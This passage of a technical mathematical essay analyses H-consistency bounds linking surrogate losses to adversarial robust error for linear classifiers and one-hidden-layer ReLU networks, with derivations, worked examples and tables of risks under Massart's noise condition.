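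The right side of (11) also contains $\eta(x)$, which a learner rarely knows. That obstacle is easy to remove (own derivation). If the noise level $\min\{\eta(x),1-\eta(x)\}$ at an input rises by a small amount, the right side changes by $1-\tfrac{\rho}{B}s(x)$ times that amount. This multiplier is never positive, since $s(x)\ge B/\rho$. Noise therefore only lowers the bound, and setting it to zero leaves a valid inequality:

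$$R_\gamma(h)\ \le\ \frac{\rho}{B}\Big(R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)-\mathbb E_x\big[1-s(x)\big]\Big).\tag{12}$$

The average $\mathbb E_x[1-s(x)]$ depends only on the norms of the inputs, so a learner can estimate it from unlabelled data.

Inequality (12) has a short proof that uses no conditional risks. It is enough to show that $\ell_\gamma\le\tfrac{\rho}{B}\big(\tilde\Phi_\rho-1+s(x)\big)$ at every example. If the attack succeeds, $\tilde\Phi_\rho=1$ and the right side is $\tfrac{\rho}{B}s(x)\ge1$. If the attack fails, the left side is 0 and the right side is nonnegative, because $\tilde\Phi_\rho\ge 1-s(x)$ for every member of the class.

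So the case $B<\rho$ is not as far from domination as it looks. For robust margins up to $B$, which are all that the class can reach within distance $\gamma$ of the origin,

$$\Phi_\rho(t)=1-\frac{B}{\rho}\big(1-\Phi_B(t)\big),$$

where $\Phi_B$ is the $\rho$-margin loss with scale $B$. On such inputs, minimising $\Phi_\rho$ is the same as minimising $\Phi_B$, and (12) is the statement that the supremum-based version of $\Phi_B$ is at least as large as the adversarial loss. The factor $\rho/B$ converts one scale into the other. A learner who starts with $\rho=10B$ and sees a factor of 10 has not chosen a worse loss for these inputs, but has measured the same loss in larger units.

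### The simulation

*H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the paper that introduced these bounds, illustrates (10) on one-dimensional data from a distribution with three parts. It also plots two bounds that require Massart's noise condition, for the supremum-based hinge and sigmoid losses. The attack radius is $\gamma=0.1$, and the losses use $\rho=1$ and $k=1$.

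| Probability | Label | Input |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | $-1$ | $x=1$ |
| 1/16 | $+1$ | $x=-1$ |
| 7/8 | $-1$ | normal with mean $\gamma-\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, cut off outside $[-1,\gamma-\sigma]$ |

The classifier is $h(x)=-5x$. Awasthi and colleagues estimated each risk from 10 million samples and reported that all three bounds become tight as $\sigma$ tends to zero.

The labels have no noise, so Massart's condition holds with $\beta=\tfrac12$, its largest possible value. According to the paper, all three bounds then reduce to $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$. The simulation therefore tests whether the surrogate risk is at least the adversarial risk, which is true for every classifier and every distribution.

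The risks can be computed without sampling (own calculation). On the two outer inputs the robust margin is $5-0.5=4.5$. On the large group it is $5x-0.5$, which is at most $-5\sigma$, so the attack always succeeds there. The robust error is therefore exactly $7/8$.

| $\sigma$ | Robust error | $\rho$-margin risk | Hinge risk | Sigmoid risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 | 0.9537 | 0.9534 |
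| 0.001 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 | 0.8829 | 0.8829 |
| 0.0001 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 | 0.8758 | 0.8758 |

The $\rho$-margin risk equals the robust error at every $\sigma$ in the table, so this loss does not need the limit. The hinge risk exceeds the robust error by about $7.9\sigma$. The sigmoid risk behaves almost identically, but it levels off about 0.00003 above $7/8$ because the sigmoid loss at a margin of 4.5 is not quite zero.

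Some text copies of the paper drop the minus sign and print $h(x)=5x$. That cannot be the classifier in the experiment, because the hinge bound would be far from tight. It misclassifies all the data, so its robust error is 1, while its hinge risk tends to about 2.56 as $\sigma$ shrinks.

The agreement in the table comes from a classifier that no sensible training run would return. Nearly all of the large group lies within $\gamma$ of the origin, where the attacker can always make a linear function without a bias misclassify the input. The function $h(x)=-5x-1$ has the same slope as the classifier in the table but a bias of $-1$. For small $\sigma$, its robust margins are 5.5 and 3.5 on the two outer inputs and just under 1 on the large group, so its robust error is practically zero. The simulation checks the bound only where the robust estimation error is about $7/8$ and the factor is 1.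 The single input at the origin is a better test because (10) holds with equality there for every ratio $B/\rho$ and every robust estimation error from 0 to 1.

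## The bound for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks

No formula gives the robust margin of a ReLU network at an input, but the bound for networks doesn't need one. The proof of (9) used only two properties of the linear class: it contains $-h$ whenever it contains $h$, and at every input some member has a positive robust margin. The network class $\mathcal H_{\text{NN}}$ has both. Flipping the sign of every $u_j$ flips the sign of the network, and the class contains positive constants. So (8) and (9) hold for networks as soon as the largest robust margin in the class replaces the linear one:

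$$\bar m_{\text{NN}}(x)=\sup_{h\in\mathcal H_{\text{NN}}}\ \min_{\|x-x'\|_p\le\gamma}h(x').$$

Let $m$ be the smallest value of $\bar m_{\text{NN}}(x)$ over all inputs in the unit ball. For every network in the class and every distribution, Zhong obtains

$$R_\gamma(h)-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H_{\text{NN}})\ \le\ \frac{\rho}{\min\{m,\rho\}}\Big(R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{NN}})+M_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{NN}})\Big)-M_{\ell_\gamma}(\mathcal H_{\text{NN}}).\tag{13}$$

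He also shows that no smaller factor works for all distributions.

### The value of $m$

According to Zhong, $m$ has no explicit expression, so he replaces it with a lower bound. Setting every $w_j$ to zero turns the network into the constant $(b)_+\sum_j u_j$, which the attacker can't change. With $b=B$ and $\sum_j u_j=\Lambda$, this constant is $\Lambda B$. Hence $m\ge\Lambda B$, and (13) remains true with $\Lambda B$ in place of $m$.

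The replacement in fact loses nothing (own derivation). At the origin every unit outputs $(b)_+\le B$, so $h(0)\le\Lambda B$ for every network in the class. The robust margin at the origin for the label $+1$ is at most $h(0)$, because the attacker may leave the input alone. So $m\le\Lambda B$, and therefore

$$m=\Lambda B.$$

Zhong's appendix contains both halves of this argument but does not combine them. A few lines after the lower bound, he shows that $\bar m_{\text{NN}}(x)$ is at most $\Lambda\big(B+W\max\{\|x\|_p-\gamma,0\}\big)$, which equals $\Lambda B$ when $\|x\|_p\le\gamma$.

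That upper bound is exact at every input, not only near the origin (own derivation). The attacker can move $x$ to the point of the ball closest to the origin, whose norm is $\max\{\|x\|_p-\gamma,0\}$, and no network scores more there than the upper bound. If $\|x\|_p\le\gamma$, the constant $\Lambda B$ attains it. If $\|x\|_p>\gamma$, a single unit is enough: take $h(x')=\Lambda(w\cdot x'+B)_+$ with $\|w\|_q=W$ and $w\cdot x=W\|x\|_p$. By Hölder's inequality, $w\cdot x'\ge W(\|x\|_p-\gamma)$ throughout the ball. So

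$$\bar m_{\text{NN}}(x)=\Lambda\big(B+W\max\{\|x\|_p-\gamma,\,0\}\big),\tag{14}$$

which is $\Lambda$ times the largest robust margin (7) of the linear class. Zhong describes the network bound as the linear one with $\Lambda B$ in place of $B$. That is right for the factor, but in the gap $\Lambda W$ also takes the place of $W$.

If the data are bounded away from the origin, (14) gives a smaller factor, as it did for linear classifiers. When $\|x\|_p\ge r>\gamma$ for almost every input, $\Lambda\big(B+W(r-\gamma)\big)$ replaces $m$ in (13).

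### A numerical case

If $\Lambda=5$, $B=0.1$ and $\rho=1$, then $\Lambda B=0.5$ and the factor is 2. A network with a surrogate estimation error of 0.02 has a robust estimation error of at most 0.04 if both gaps are zero, and at most 0.06 if the surrogate gap is 0.01.

The linear class with the same $B$ has a factor of 10. The network class has a smaller factor only because its output weights can multiply a score by five, and a linear class with $B=0.5$ would also have a factor of 2. Raising $\Lambda$ to 10 or lowering $\rho$ to 0.5 brings the factor down to 1. Once the factor is 1, (13) only restates $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)$, as in the linear case.

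### Where the width and the weights enter

The factor contains neither the number of units $n$ nor the cap $W$ on the input weights. A wider network can represent far more functions, but by (14), one unit already reaches the largest robust margin at any given input, so adding units doesn't change the lowest conditional risk there.

The width $n$ affects the bound through the best risks in the class, and so through the two gaps. Adding a unit cannot raise $R^*_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{NN}})$ or $R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H_{\text{NN}})$, because the extra unit may have $u_j=0$. The gaps subtract the averages of the conditional risks from these two numbers, and those averages do not change with $n$. Both gaps therefore shrink or stay the same as $n$ grows. The cap $W$ affects the surrogate gap through both the best risk and $\bar m_{\text{NN}}(x)$.

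The step from one unit to two matters most. A network with a single unit, $u(w\cdot x+b)_+$, never changes sign, so it predicts the same label wherever its score is not zero. With two units the class already contains every linear function up to scale (own derivation). Set $b=B$ and $w_2=-w_1$, and keep $\|w_1\|_q$ below $B/(1+\gamma)$ and $W$. Both units are then active at every point the attacker can reach, and the network equals

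$$(u_1-u_2)\,w_1\cdot x+B(u_1+u_2).$$

With $u_1$ positive and $u_2$ negative, the network can equal a small multiple of any linear function. Scaling does not change the robust error, so for $n\ge2$ the networks' best robust error is at most that of the linear class.

Two small distributions illustrate how the width affects the guarantee (own calculation). Both have one positive and one negative input on a line, each with probability $\tfrac12$ and a label that matches its sign. The constants are those of the numerical case, with $W=1$ and $\gamma=0.02$. The guarantee is the right side of (13) for a network that minimises the surrogate perfectly, and the last column gives such a network's actual robust estimation error.

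| Inputs | Units | Best robust error | Best $\rho$-margin risk | Target gap | Surrogate gap | Guarantee | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm0.5$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\pm0.5$ | 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\pm0.05$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.15 | 0 |
| $\pm0.05$ | 2 or more | 0 | 0.675 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

For the inputs at $\pm0.5$, adding a second unit removes both gaps. The function $2.5(x)_+-2.5(-x)_+=2.5x$ has a robust margin of 1.2 at both inputs, which is enough for zero loss.

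For the inputs at $\pm0.05$, the second unit makes the guarantee worse. It lets the class classify both inputs robustly, so the best robust error falls to 0, but the surrogate's minimisers do not change. Adding more units does not help, because the score of any network in the class changes by at most $\Lambda W\|x-x'\|_p$ between points $x$ and $x'$. The attacker can move the two inputs to $\pm0.03$, so the two robust margins add up to at most $0.06\times5=0.3$. A network that classifies both inputs robustly therefore has a surrogate risk of at least 0.85. The single unit $5(x+0.1)_+$ has a robust margin of 0.65 on the positive input and misclassifies the other, but its surrogate risk is only 0.675.

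Again, a smaller $\rho$ fixes this. Two units with $b=0.1$ and output weights $\pm2.5$ reach a robust margin of 0.15 at both inputs. At $\rho=0.15$, both gaps are therefore zero, the factor is 1, and every minimiser is robustly correct on both inputs. For the linear class with $W=1$, $\rho$ would have to be as low as 0.03.

### A form without the best risks

Training a network is a non-convex problem, and a learner rarely knows how far the result is from the best surrogate risk in the class. It helps that the best risks drop out when the gaps are written in full. For $\Lambda B<\rho$, the short proof of (12) carries over to networks (own derivation) and gives

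$$R_\gamma(h)\ \le\ \frac{\rho}{\Lambda B}\Big(R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)-\mathbb E_x\big[1-s(x)\big]\Big),\qquad s(x)=\frac{\min\{\bar m_{\text{NN}}(x),\rho\}}{\rho}.\tag{15}$$

The bound no longer depends on the width. In the numerical case with $W=1$ and $\gamma=0.02$, suppose a fifth of the inputs lie within 0.02 of the origin and the rest have norm at least 0.12. Then $s(x)$ is 0.5 on the first group and 1 on the second, and the average in (15) is 0.1. A network with a surrogate risk of 0.14 has a robust error of at most 0.08, whereas $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)$ alone gives a bound of 0.14.

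The difficulty is the surrogate risk itself. Attacks on a network can underestimate it, and (15) with too low a number is no longer a guarantee. A safe number needs a lower bound on the robust margin, for example

$$m_h(x,y)\ \ge\ y\,h(x)-\gamma\sum_j|u_j|\,\|w_j\|_q .$$

This is quick to compute but can be loose. For the two-unit network $\tfrac12(x+0.1)_++\tfrac12(-x+0.1)_+$ from the first section, it gives $-0.05$, while the robust margin is 0.1.

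### Networks without a bias

Awasthi and colleagues studied networks without a bias in 2021. For these networks, on inputs with 2-norms between $\gamma$ and 1, formula (14) with $B=0$ gives a largest robust margin of $\Lambda W(\|x\|_2-\gamma)$, which tends to zero as $\|x\|_2$ approaches $\gamma$.

They proved two results about the supremum-based $\rho$-margin loss for this class. If $\Lambda W(1-\gamma)\ge\rho$, the loss is "pseudo-calibrated", meaning calibrated under the original definition of Bao and colleagues, which takes the lowest risk over all inputs. Under this condition, some network brings the loss down to zero at inputs of norm 1. A short proof (own derivation) is that the lowest risk over all inputs is $\min\{\eta,1-\eta\}$ for both losses and the surrogate is never below the target, so $\delta=\varepsilon$ works.

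For calibration proper, they required $\Lambda$ to be infinite. Their definition is uniform, meaning one $\delta$ must work for all inputs and all values of $\eta$. Under that definition the requirement is necessary, for the same reason that the linear bound fails without a bias (own derivation). Let $\Lambda=5$, $W=1$, $\gamma=0.02$ and $\rho=1$, so that $\Lambda W(1-\gamma)=4.9$ and the condition for pseudo-calibration holds comfortably. At an input of norm 0.021 whose label is always $+1$, the function $h=0$ has a target regret of 1 but a surrogate regret of only 0.005, which shrinks to zero as the norm approaches 0.02.

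Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, removed the requirement by letting $\delta$ depend on the input and on $\eta$. This is enough because, by inequality (9), the target regret at $x$ is below $\varepsilon$ whenever the surrogate regret at $x$ is below $\varepsilon\,s(x)$, with no condition on $\Lambda$, $W$ or $\rho$. The theorems that derive consistency from calibration still hold under this weaker notion because, as Awasthi and colleagues point out, the earlier proofs used only the non-uniform property.

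An H-consistency bound for all distributions needs a uniform link between the regrets, and the example with $h=0$ shows that none exists for networks without a bias. Adding the bias $B=0.1$ to the same class raises the surrogate regret in that example from 0.005 to 0.505. If all inputs have norm at least 0.2, the factor without a bias is $1/0.9\approx1.11$ for the constants above.

### Deeper networks

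For deeper networks, Zhong claims only that his tools should help with other hypothesis sets. His later chapter on multi-class classification again covers linear functions, networks with one hidden layer, and all measurable functions.

For the $\rho$-margin loss, the extension does not depend on network depth (own derivation). Inequality (9) holds for any class of continuous functions that contains $-h$ whenever it contains $h$ and satisfies $\bar m(x)>0$ at every input $x$. If the class contains the constant $c>0$, then $\bar m(x)\ge c$ everywhere, and (13) holds with $c$ in place of $m$.

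Consider a second hidden layer with its own bias of at most $B$, whose units have incoming weights of 1-norm at most $V$. At the origin the first layer outputs at most $B$, the second at most $VB+B$, and the network at most $\Lambda B(1+V)$. Constant networks reach this value, so

$$m=\Lambda B(1+V).$$

With $\Lambda=5$, $B=0.1$ and $V=1$, the second layer raises $m$ from 0.5 to 1, and the factor at $\rho=1$ falls from 2 to 1, the best possible value.

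The inputs at $\pm0.05$ again show that a better factor does not guarantee a better classifier. The deeper network's score still changes by at most $\Lambda VW=5$ per unit of distance, so a network that is robustly right on both inputs still has a surrogate risk of at least 0.85. A network that is robustly right on only one input can now reach a margin above 1 there, which gives it a risk of 0.5. Every minimiser of the surrogate therefore still has a robust error of $\tfrac12$, although the best robust error in the class is 0. All of that error now comes from the surrogate gap, which is $\tfrac12$.

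## Convex and symmetric surrogates: no general bound, and a bound under low noise

The bounds so far all concern the $\rho$-margin loss, but adversarial training in practice mostly uses the supremum of a convex loss, such as the hinge or logistic loss. For these losses and the sigmoid loss, no useful bound holds for all distributions, which can be proved using a single input.

### One input with balanced labels

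The theorem requires the class to contain the zero function and, for some input $x_0$, one function that is positive on the whole ball around $x_0$ and another that is negative on it. The linear class and the networks meet both conditions. A margin loss $\Phi$ is symmetric if $\Phi(t)+\Phi(-t)$ is the same for every $t$. This sum is 2 for the sigmoid loss and 1 for the ramp loss $\min\{1,\max\{0,(1-t)/2\}\}$.

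Under these conditions, suppose $\tilde\Phi$ is the supremum-based version of a convex or symmetric loss. Then every non-decreasing $f$ that satisfies (3) for all distributions has $f(t)\ge\tfrac12$ for every $t\ge0$. Awasthi and colleagues proved this in 2022 for convex losses and the sigmoid loss, and Zhong states it for all symmetric losses.

For the proof, put all the probability on $x_0$ and let $\eta=\tfrac12$. A function that keeps one sign on the ball has a robust error of $\tfrac12$, which is the best possible, and the zero function has a robust error of 1. The attacker may also leave $x_0$ where it is, so the supremum is at least the plain loss at $x_0$, and for every $h$ in the class

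$$C_{\tilde\Phi}(h,x_0,\tfrac12)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Phi(h(x_0))+\tfrac12\Phi(-h(x_0))\ \ge\ \Phi(0).$$

If $\Phi$ is convex, the second step follows from the definition of convexity. If $\Phi$ is symmetric, the step is an equality, because $\Phi(t)+\Phi(-t)$ is constant and so equals $2\Phi(0)$. The zero function attains the value $\Phi(0)$, since no attack changes its score. Its surrogate estimation error is therefore 0, while its robust estimation error is $\tfrac12$. Hence $f(0)\ge\tfrac12$, and because $f$ is non-decreasing, $f(t)\ge\tfrac12$ for all $t\ge 0$.

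Zhong's proof compares the two robust margins at $x_0$ and assumes that $\Phi$ is non-increasing. The version above does not need that assumption (own derivation).

The $\rho$-margin loss is neither convex nor symmetric. The sum $\Phi_\rho(t)+\Phi_\rho(-t)$ is largest at $t=0$, so zero is the worst score at a balanced input. The table gives the risks of three constant functions at such an input, with $k=1$ and $\rho=1$ (own calculation).

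| Constant | Robust error | Hinge | Sigmoid | Logistic | $\rho$-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.045 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.173 | 0.5 |

The hinge and sigmoid losses have the same value for the worst function, which is the zero function, as for the best ones. The logistic loss is worse, because it is lower for the zero function than for any other.

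The same problem arises when the labels are only nearly tied. At $\eta=0.51$, with $B=1$, the surrogate regret of the zero function is 0.02 for the hinge loss and about 0.0003 for the logistic loss, while its robust regret is 0.51. Removing the zero function from the class does not help if the class still contains functions that change sign around $x_0$ and have arbitrarily small scores there, because their surrogate risk can be arbitrarily close to $\Phi(0)$.

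### What the theorem adds to the calibration result

In 2021, Awasthi and colleagues had already proved that supremum-based convex losses are not calibrated for classes of this kind. A bound with $f(0)=0$ and $f$ continuous at zero implies consistency, which in turn implies calibration, so their result rules out every such bound for these losses. The 2022 theorem adds the value $\tfrac12$ and extends the negative result to the sigmoid loss, which is not convex and which the earlier paper did not study.

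This result is consistent with the calibration of the supremum-based sigmoid loss for $\mathcal H_{\text{unit}}$. Every weight vector in $\mathcal H_{\text{unit}}$ has norm 1, so the class contains neither the zero function nor any function close to it. Take an input $x$ of norm 1, with $\gamma=0.1$, $k=1$ and $\eta=\tfrac12$ (own calculation). A weight vector perpendicular to $x$ has a robust margin of $-0.1$ for both labels and a surrogate risk of 1.100. The robust classifier $w=x$ has margins of 0.9 and $-1.1$ and a lower surrogate risk, 1.042. In $\mathcal H_{\text{lin}}$, the zero function has a lower risk than both, 1, because the attack cannot change the output of a flat function.

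For the linear class, the $\rho$-margin loss also forces $f(0)\ge\tfrac12$ in definition (3), but only through its minimizability gap, which inequality (5) accounts for. The proof shows more than the theorem states, because for a convex or symmetric loss (5) itself fails. On the single input $x_0$ both minimizability gaps are zero, so setting $h=0$ in (5) gives $\Psi(\tfrac12)\le0$.

### Massart's condition

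Balanced labels cause the trouble, so a natural remedy is to exclude them. A distribution satisfies Massart's noise condition with a constant $\beta$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$ (and $\beta>0$) if

$$|\eta(x)-\tfrac12|\ge\beta\quad\text{for almost every }x.$$

The likelier label then has a probability of at least $\tfrac12+\beta$ at almost every input. Labels without noise satisfy the condition with $\beta=\tfrac12$.

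Zhong derives the bounds from a modified error transformation. They also have a short direct proof (own derivation). Let $S=\min\{B,1\}$ for the hinge loss and $S=\tanh(kB)$ for the sigmoid loss, and let $\eta\ge\tfrac12$, so that $+1$ is the more likely label. The constant function $\min\{B,1\}$ for the hinge loss, or $B$ for the sigmoid loss, has conditional surrogate risk $1-(2\eta-1)S$ at $x$, so the lowest conditional surrogate risk in the class is at most this value.

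Now suppose that $h$ is not positive on the whole ball around $x$. Then some $x'$ in the ball has a score $s=h(x')\le0$. The attacker can use this point for either label, so

$$C_{\tilde\Phi}(h,x,\eta)\ \ge\ \eta\,\Phi(s)+(1-\eta)\,\Phi(-s)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(\Phi(s)+\Phi(-s)\big)\ \ge\ \Phi(0)=1.$$

The middle step holds because $\Phi(s)\ge\Phi(-s)$ and $\eta\ge\tfrac12$. Every function that fails to be robustly right for the likelier label therefore satisfies

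$$\Delta C_{\tilde\Phi}(h,x)\ \ge\ (2\eta-1)\,S.\tag{16}$$

Its robust regret depends on how it fails. If it is negative on the whole ball, the regret is $2\eta-1$, and the exchange rate between the two regrets is at most $1/S$. This is also the factor that Zhong finds for the hinge and sigmoid losses in ordinary classification, where no other mistake exists. If $h$ is zero somewhere in the ball or changes sign there, the robust regret is $\eta$, and the exchange rate rises to

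$$\frac{\eta}{(2\eta-1)\,S},\qquad\text{which is at most}\qquad\frac{1+2\beta}{4\beta\,S}$$

under Massart's condition, because $\eta/(2\eta-1)$ falls as $\eta$ grows. Inequality (6) with a linear $\Gamma$ then gives, for every $h\in\mathcal H_{\text{lin}}$,

$$R_\gamma(h)-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\ \le\ \frac{1+2\beta}{4\beta\,S}\Big(R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})+M_{\tilde\Phi}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\Big)-M_{\ell_\gamma}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}}).\tag{17}$$

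The proof uses no member of the class except constants. For networks it is enough to replace $B$ by $\Lambda B$ in $S$.

### The price of noise

The published low-noise bounds for the adversarial loss cover the hinge and sigmoid losses only. The argument above extends to the logistic loss (own derivation), for which a constant score can reduce the risk below 1 by only

$$1+\eta\log_2\eta+(1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta)$$

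when $\eta$ is close to $\tfrac12$. This amount shrinks with the square of the distance between $\eta$ and $\tfrac12$, whereas for the hinge loss it shrinks in proportion to the distance. The table gives the factors for $B=1$. For the sigmoid loss, the hinge factor must be divided by $\tanh(k)$, which is 0.76 for $k=1$ and 0.96 for $k=2$.

| $\beta$ | Least probability of the likelier label | Hinge factor $\frac{1+2\beta}{4\beta}$ | Logistic factor |
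|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 20.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 25.5 | about 1,770 |

With $\beta=0.1$, a surrogate estimation error of 0.02 and no gaps, the hinge loss gives a bound of 0.06 on the robust estimation error. For networks with $\Lambda=5$ and $B=0.1$, $S$ is 0.5 and the bound is 0.12. For the same networks, the sigmoid loss gives a bound of 0.13 with $k=1$ and 0.062 with $k=4$, because a steeper sigmoid has the same effect as a smaller $\rho$.

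No smaller factor is possible (own derivation). For a single input at the origin with $\eta=\tfrac12+\beta$ and $h=0$, both gaps are zero, the robust estimation error is $\tfrac12+\beta$, and the surrogate estimation error is $2\beta S$, so (17) holds with equality. The published simulation does not test this because the factor there is 1.

Something survives even without a noise condition (own derivation). The robust regret at $x$ never exceeds the probability of the likelier label. If $\eta\ge\tfrac12$ and $h$ is not robustly right for that label, then (16) gives

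$$\Delta C_{\ell_\gamma}(h,x)\ \le\ \eta=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2\eta-1)\ \le\ \tfrac12+\frac{\Delta C_{\tilde\Phi}(h,x)}{2S}.$$

Averaging over $x$ yields, for every distribution,

$$R_\gamma(h)-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})+M_{\ell_\gamma}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\ \le\ \frac12+\frac{1}{2S}\Big(R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})+M_{\tilde\Phi}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\Big).\tag{18}$$

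So the $\tfrac12$ in the negative theorem is exact. On distributions without gaps, the robust error of a perfect minimiser of the hinge or sigmoid surrogate can exceed the best robust error by $\tfrac12$ but not by more. This guarantee is weak, though slightly stronger than the "no useful guarantee" of the 2022 paper. Inequality (18) is the better of the two only when the bracket exceeds $2\beta S$. For this to happen at $\beta=0.01$ and $S=1$, the surrogate estimation error and the gap must add up to more than 0.02.

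### When a few inputs are ambiguous

Massart's condition is strict. If $\eta$ varies continuously over a connected region of inputs, and each label is more likely somewhere in that region, then $\eta$ equals $\tfrac12$ at some point and the condition fails for every $\beta$. A learner can seldom check the condition, because a sample rarely contains the same input twice.

The bound can be extended to the case where the condition fails on a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs (own derivation). The robust regret at each of these inputs is at most $\tfrac12+\beta$, so it is enough to add $(\tfrac12+\beta)\delta$ to the right side of (17). With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this term is 0.03.

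In this form $\beta$ is no longer a property of the data but a threshold that the analyst can choose. A higher threshold lowers the factor but leaves more exceptions. Suppose $\eta(x)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $\delta=2\beta$, with $S=1$ and a surrogate estimation error and gap that add up to 0.01. The best choice is $\beta\approx0.05$, which gives a guarantee of about 0.11. For small surrogate errors $e$, the guarantee grows like $\sqrt e$ rather than linearly, so the linear rate in (17) depends on there being no ambiguous inputs.

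### Two noisy clusters

The low-noise bound is informative for some data (own calculation). Suppose the input is $0.5$ or $-0.5$ with equal probability, and the label matches the input's sign with probability 0.6, so $\beta=0.1$. With $\gamma=0.02$, $W=2$ and $B=1$, the hinge factor is 3.

The best robust error is 0.4, all of it due to label noise, and the target gap is 0. The function $h(x)=2x$ has the lowest hinge risk in the class, 0.84. The lowest conditional hinge risk at each input is 0.8, so the surrogate gap is 0.04.

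| Classifier | Robust error | Robust estimation error | Hinge estimation error | Bound (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h(x)=2x$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| $h(x)=1.5x$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| $h=1$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| $h=0$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.6 |

For $h(x)=2x$ the bound implies a robust error of at most 0.52, compared with 0.84 from the inequality $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$. For $h=0$ the bound is exact. The constant $h=1$ has the same hinge risk as $h=0$, so no bound that depends only on the hinge risk could guarantee a lower robust error for $h=1$.

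The $\rho$-margin loss still does better here. With $\rho=1$ its factor in (10) is 1 and its gap is 0.024, so its minimisers have a robust estimation error of at most 0.024.

### Low noise does not give consistency

Zhong notes that the low-noise bounds also give $\epsilon$-consistency. This guarantee depends on the surrogate gap, which Massart's condition does not make small.

In the example of two overlapping balls, with inputs at $\pm0.05$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $W=B=1$, the labels have no noise, so $\beta=\tfrac12$ and the hinge factor is 1. The zero function still minimises the hinge risk, and inequality (17) guarantees only that its robust estimation error is at most $\tfrac12$. The error is exactly $\tfrac12$, and the gap accounts for all of it.

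The sigmoid loss does no better (own calculation). The two robust margins sum to at most zero, so the sigmoid risk is at least 1, and every constant function attains 1. The gap is $\tanh(k)$ and the factor is $1/\tanh(k)$, so the guarantee for the zero function is again exactly $\tfrac12$. The zero function is the only minimiser of the supremum-based logistic loss on these noiseless data, so a learner who minimises that loss exactly ends up with the worst classifier in the class.

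Massart's condition does not help because it restricts the labels only before the attack. The attacker can move both inputs to 0, where the two labels are then equally likely, as at the single balanced input in the negative theorem. This balanced point also determines which surrogates are consistent over all measurable functions.

With $\gamma=0.02$ the balls no longer overlap, and the losses rank in a different order. The table gives the robust error of the surrogate's minimisers in the linear class, with $\rho=1$ and $k=1$ (own calculation).

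| Surrogate | $\gamma=0.1$ (best error 0.5) | $\gamma=0.02$ (best error 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$-margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | 0.5, but 1 for $h=0$ | 0 or 0.5 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5, but 1 for $h=0$ | 0 |
| Logistic | 1 | 0 |

At the smaller radius, every function $x+b$ with $|b|\le0.97$ minimises the hinge risk, but only those with $|b|<0.03$ are robustly right on both inputs. The logistic and sigmoid losses both have $h(x)=x$ as their only minimiser, the logistic because a strictly convex loss favours equal margins and the sigmoid because it is steepest at zero. Inequality (17) does not explain this success, because its guarantee for a perfect minimiser is 0.97 for the hinge loss and 0.98 for the sigmoid loss. The $\rho$-margin loss is the only one of the four with a useful distribution-independent inequality of the form (5), and also the only one whose minimisers all fail, though a smaller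 $\rho$ would fix this.

How often does the gap vanish, so that (17) gives true consistency? For the linear class, hardly ever (own derivation). Take $B\ge1$ and the hinge loss. At an input where the label is noisy and $+1$ is likelier, a function reaches the lowest conditional risk only if it equals 1 on the whole ball. A linear function that is constant on a ball is constant everywhere, so it can't also be optimal at inputs where $-1$ is likelier. The hinge gap is therefore zero in two cases only:

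- The same label is the likelier one at almost every input. The constant 1 or $-1$ then has the best robust error.
- The labels have no noise, and some member of the class has a robust margin of at least 1 on almost every example. The lowest hinge risk is then zero, and $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$ already gives consistency.

Even the second case does not arise for the sigmoid loss. Its risk at an input falls as the bias moves towards the sign of the likelier label, so the best function has $b=B$ where $+1$ is likelier and $b=-B$ where $-1$ is likelier, and no single function has both biases.

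## What restricting the class changes

Over all measurable functions, the $\rho$-margin loss is the only one of the four losses that works on every distribution. A linear class with capped weights can reverse this ranking, even on data that a classifier in the class classifies with no robust error, and the attacker is only part of the reason.

### The criterion for all measurable functions

Write

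$$C^*_\Phi(\eta)=\inf_{s\in\mathbb R}\big[\eta\,\Phi(s)+(1-\eta)\,\Phi(-s)\big]$$

for the lowest conditional risk that any score can reach. Suppose $\Phi$ is continuous, nonnegative and non-increasing, and tends to zero for large margins. Then its supremum-based version is consistent over $\mathcal H_{\text{all}}$ for every distribution if and only if

$$C^*_\Phi(\tfrac12)<\Phi(0).\tag{19}$$

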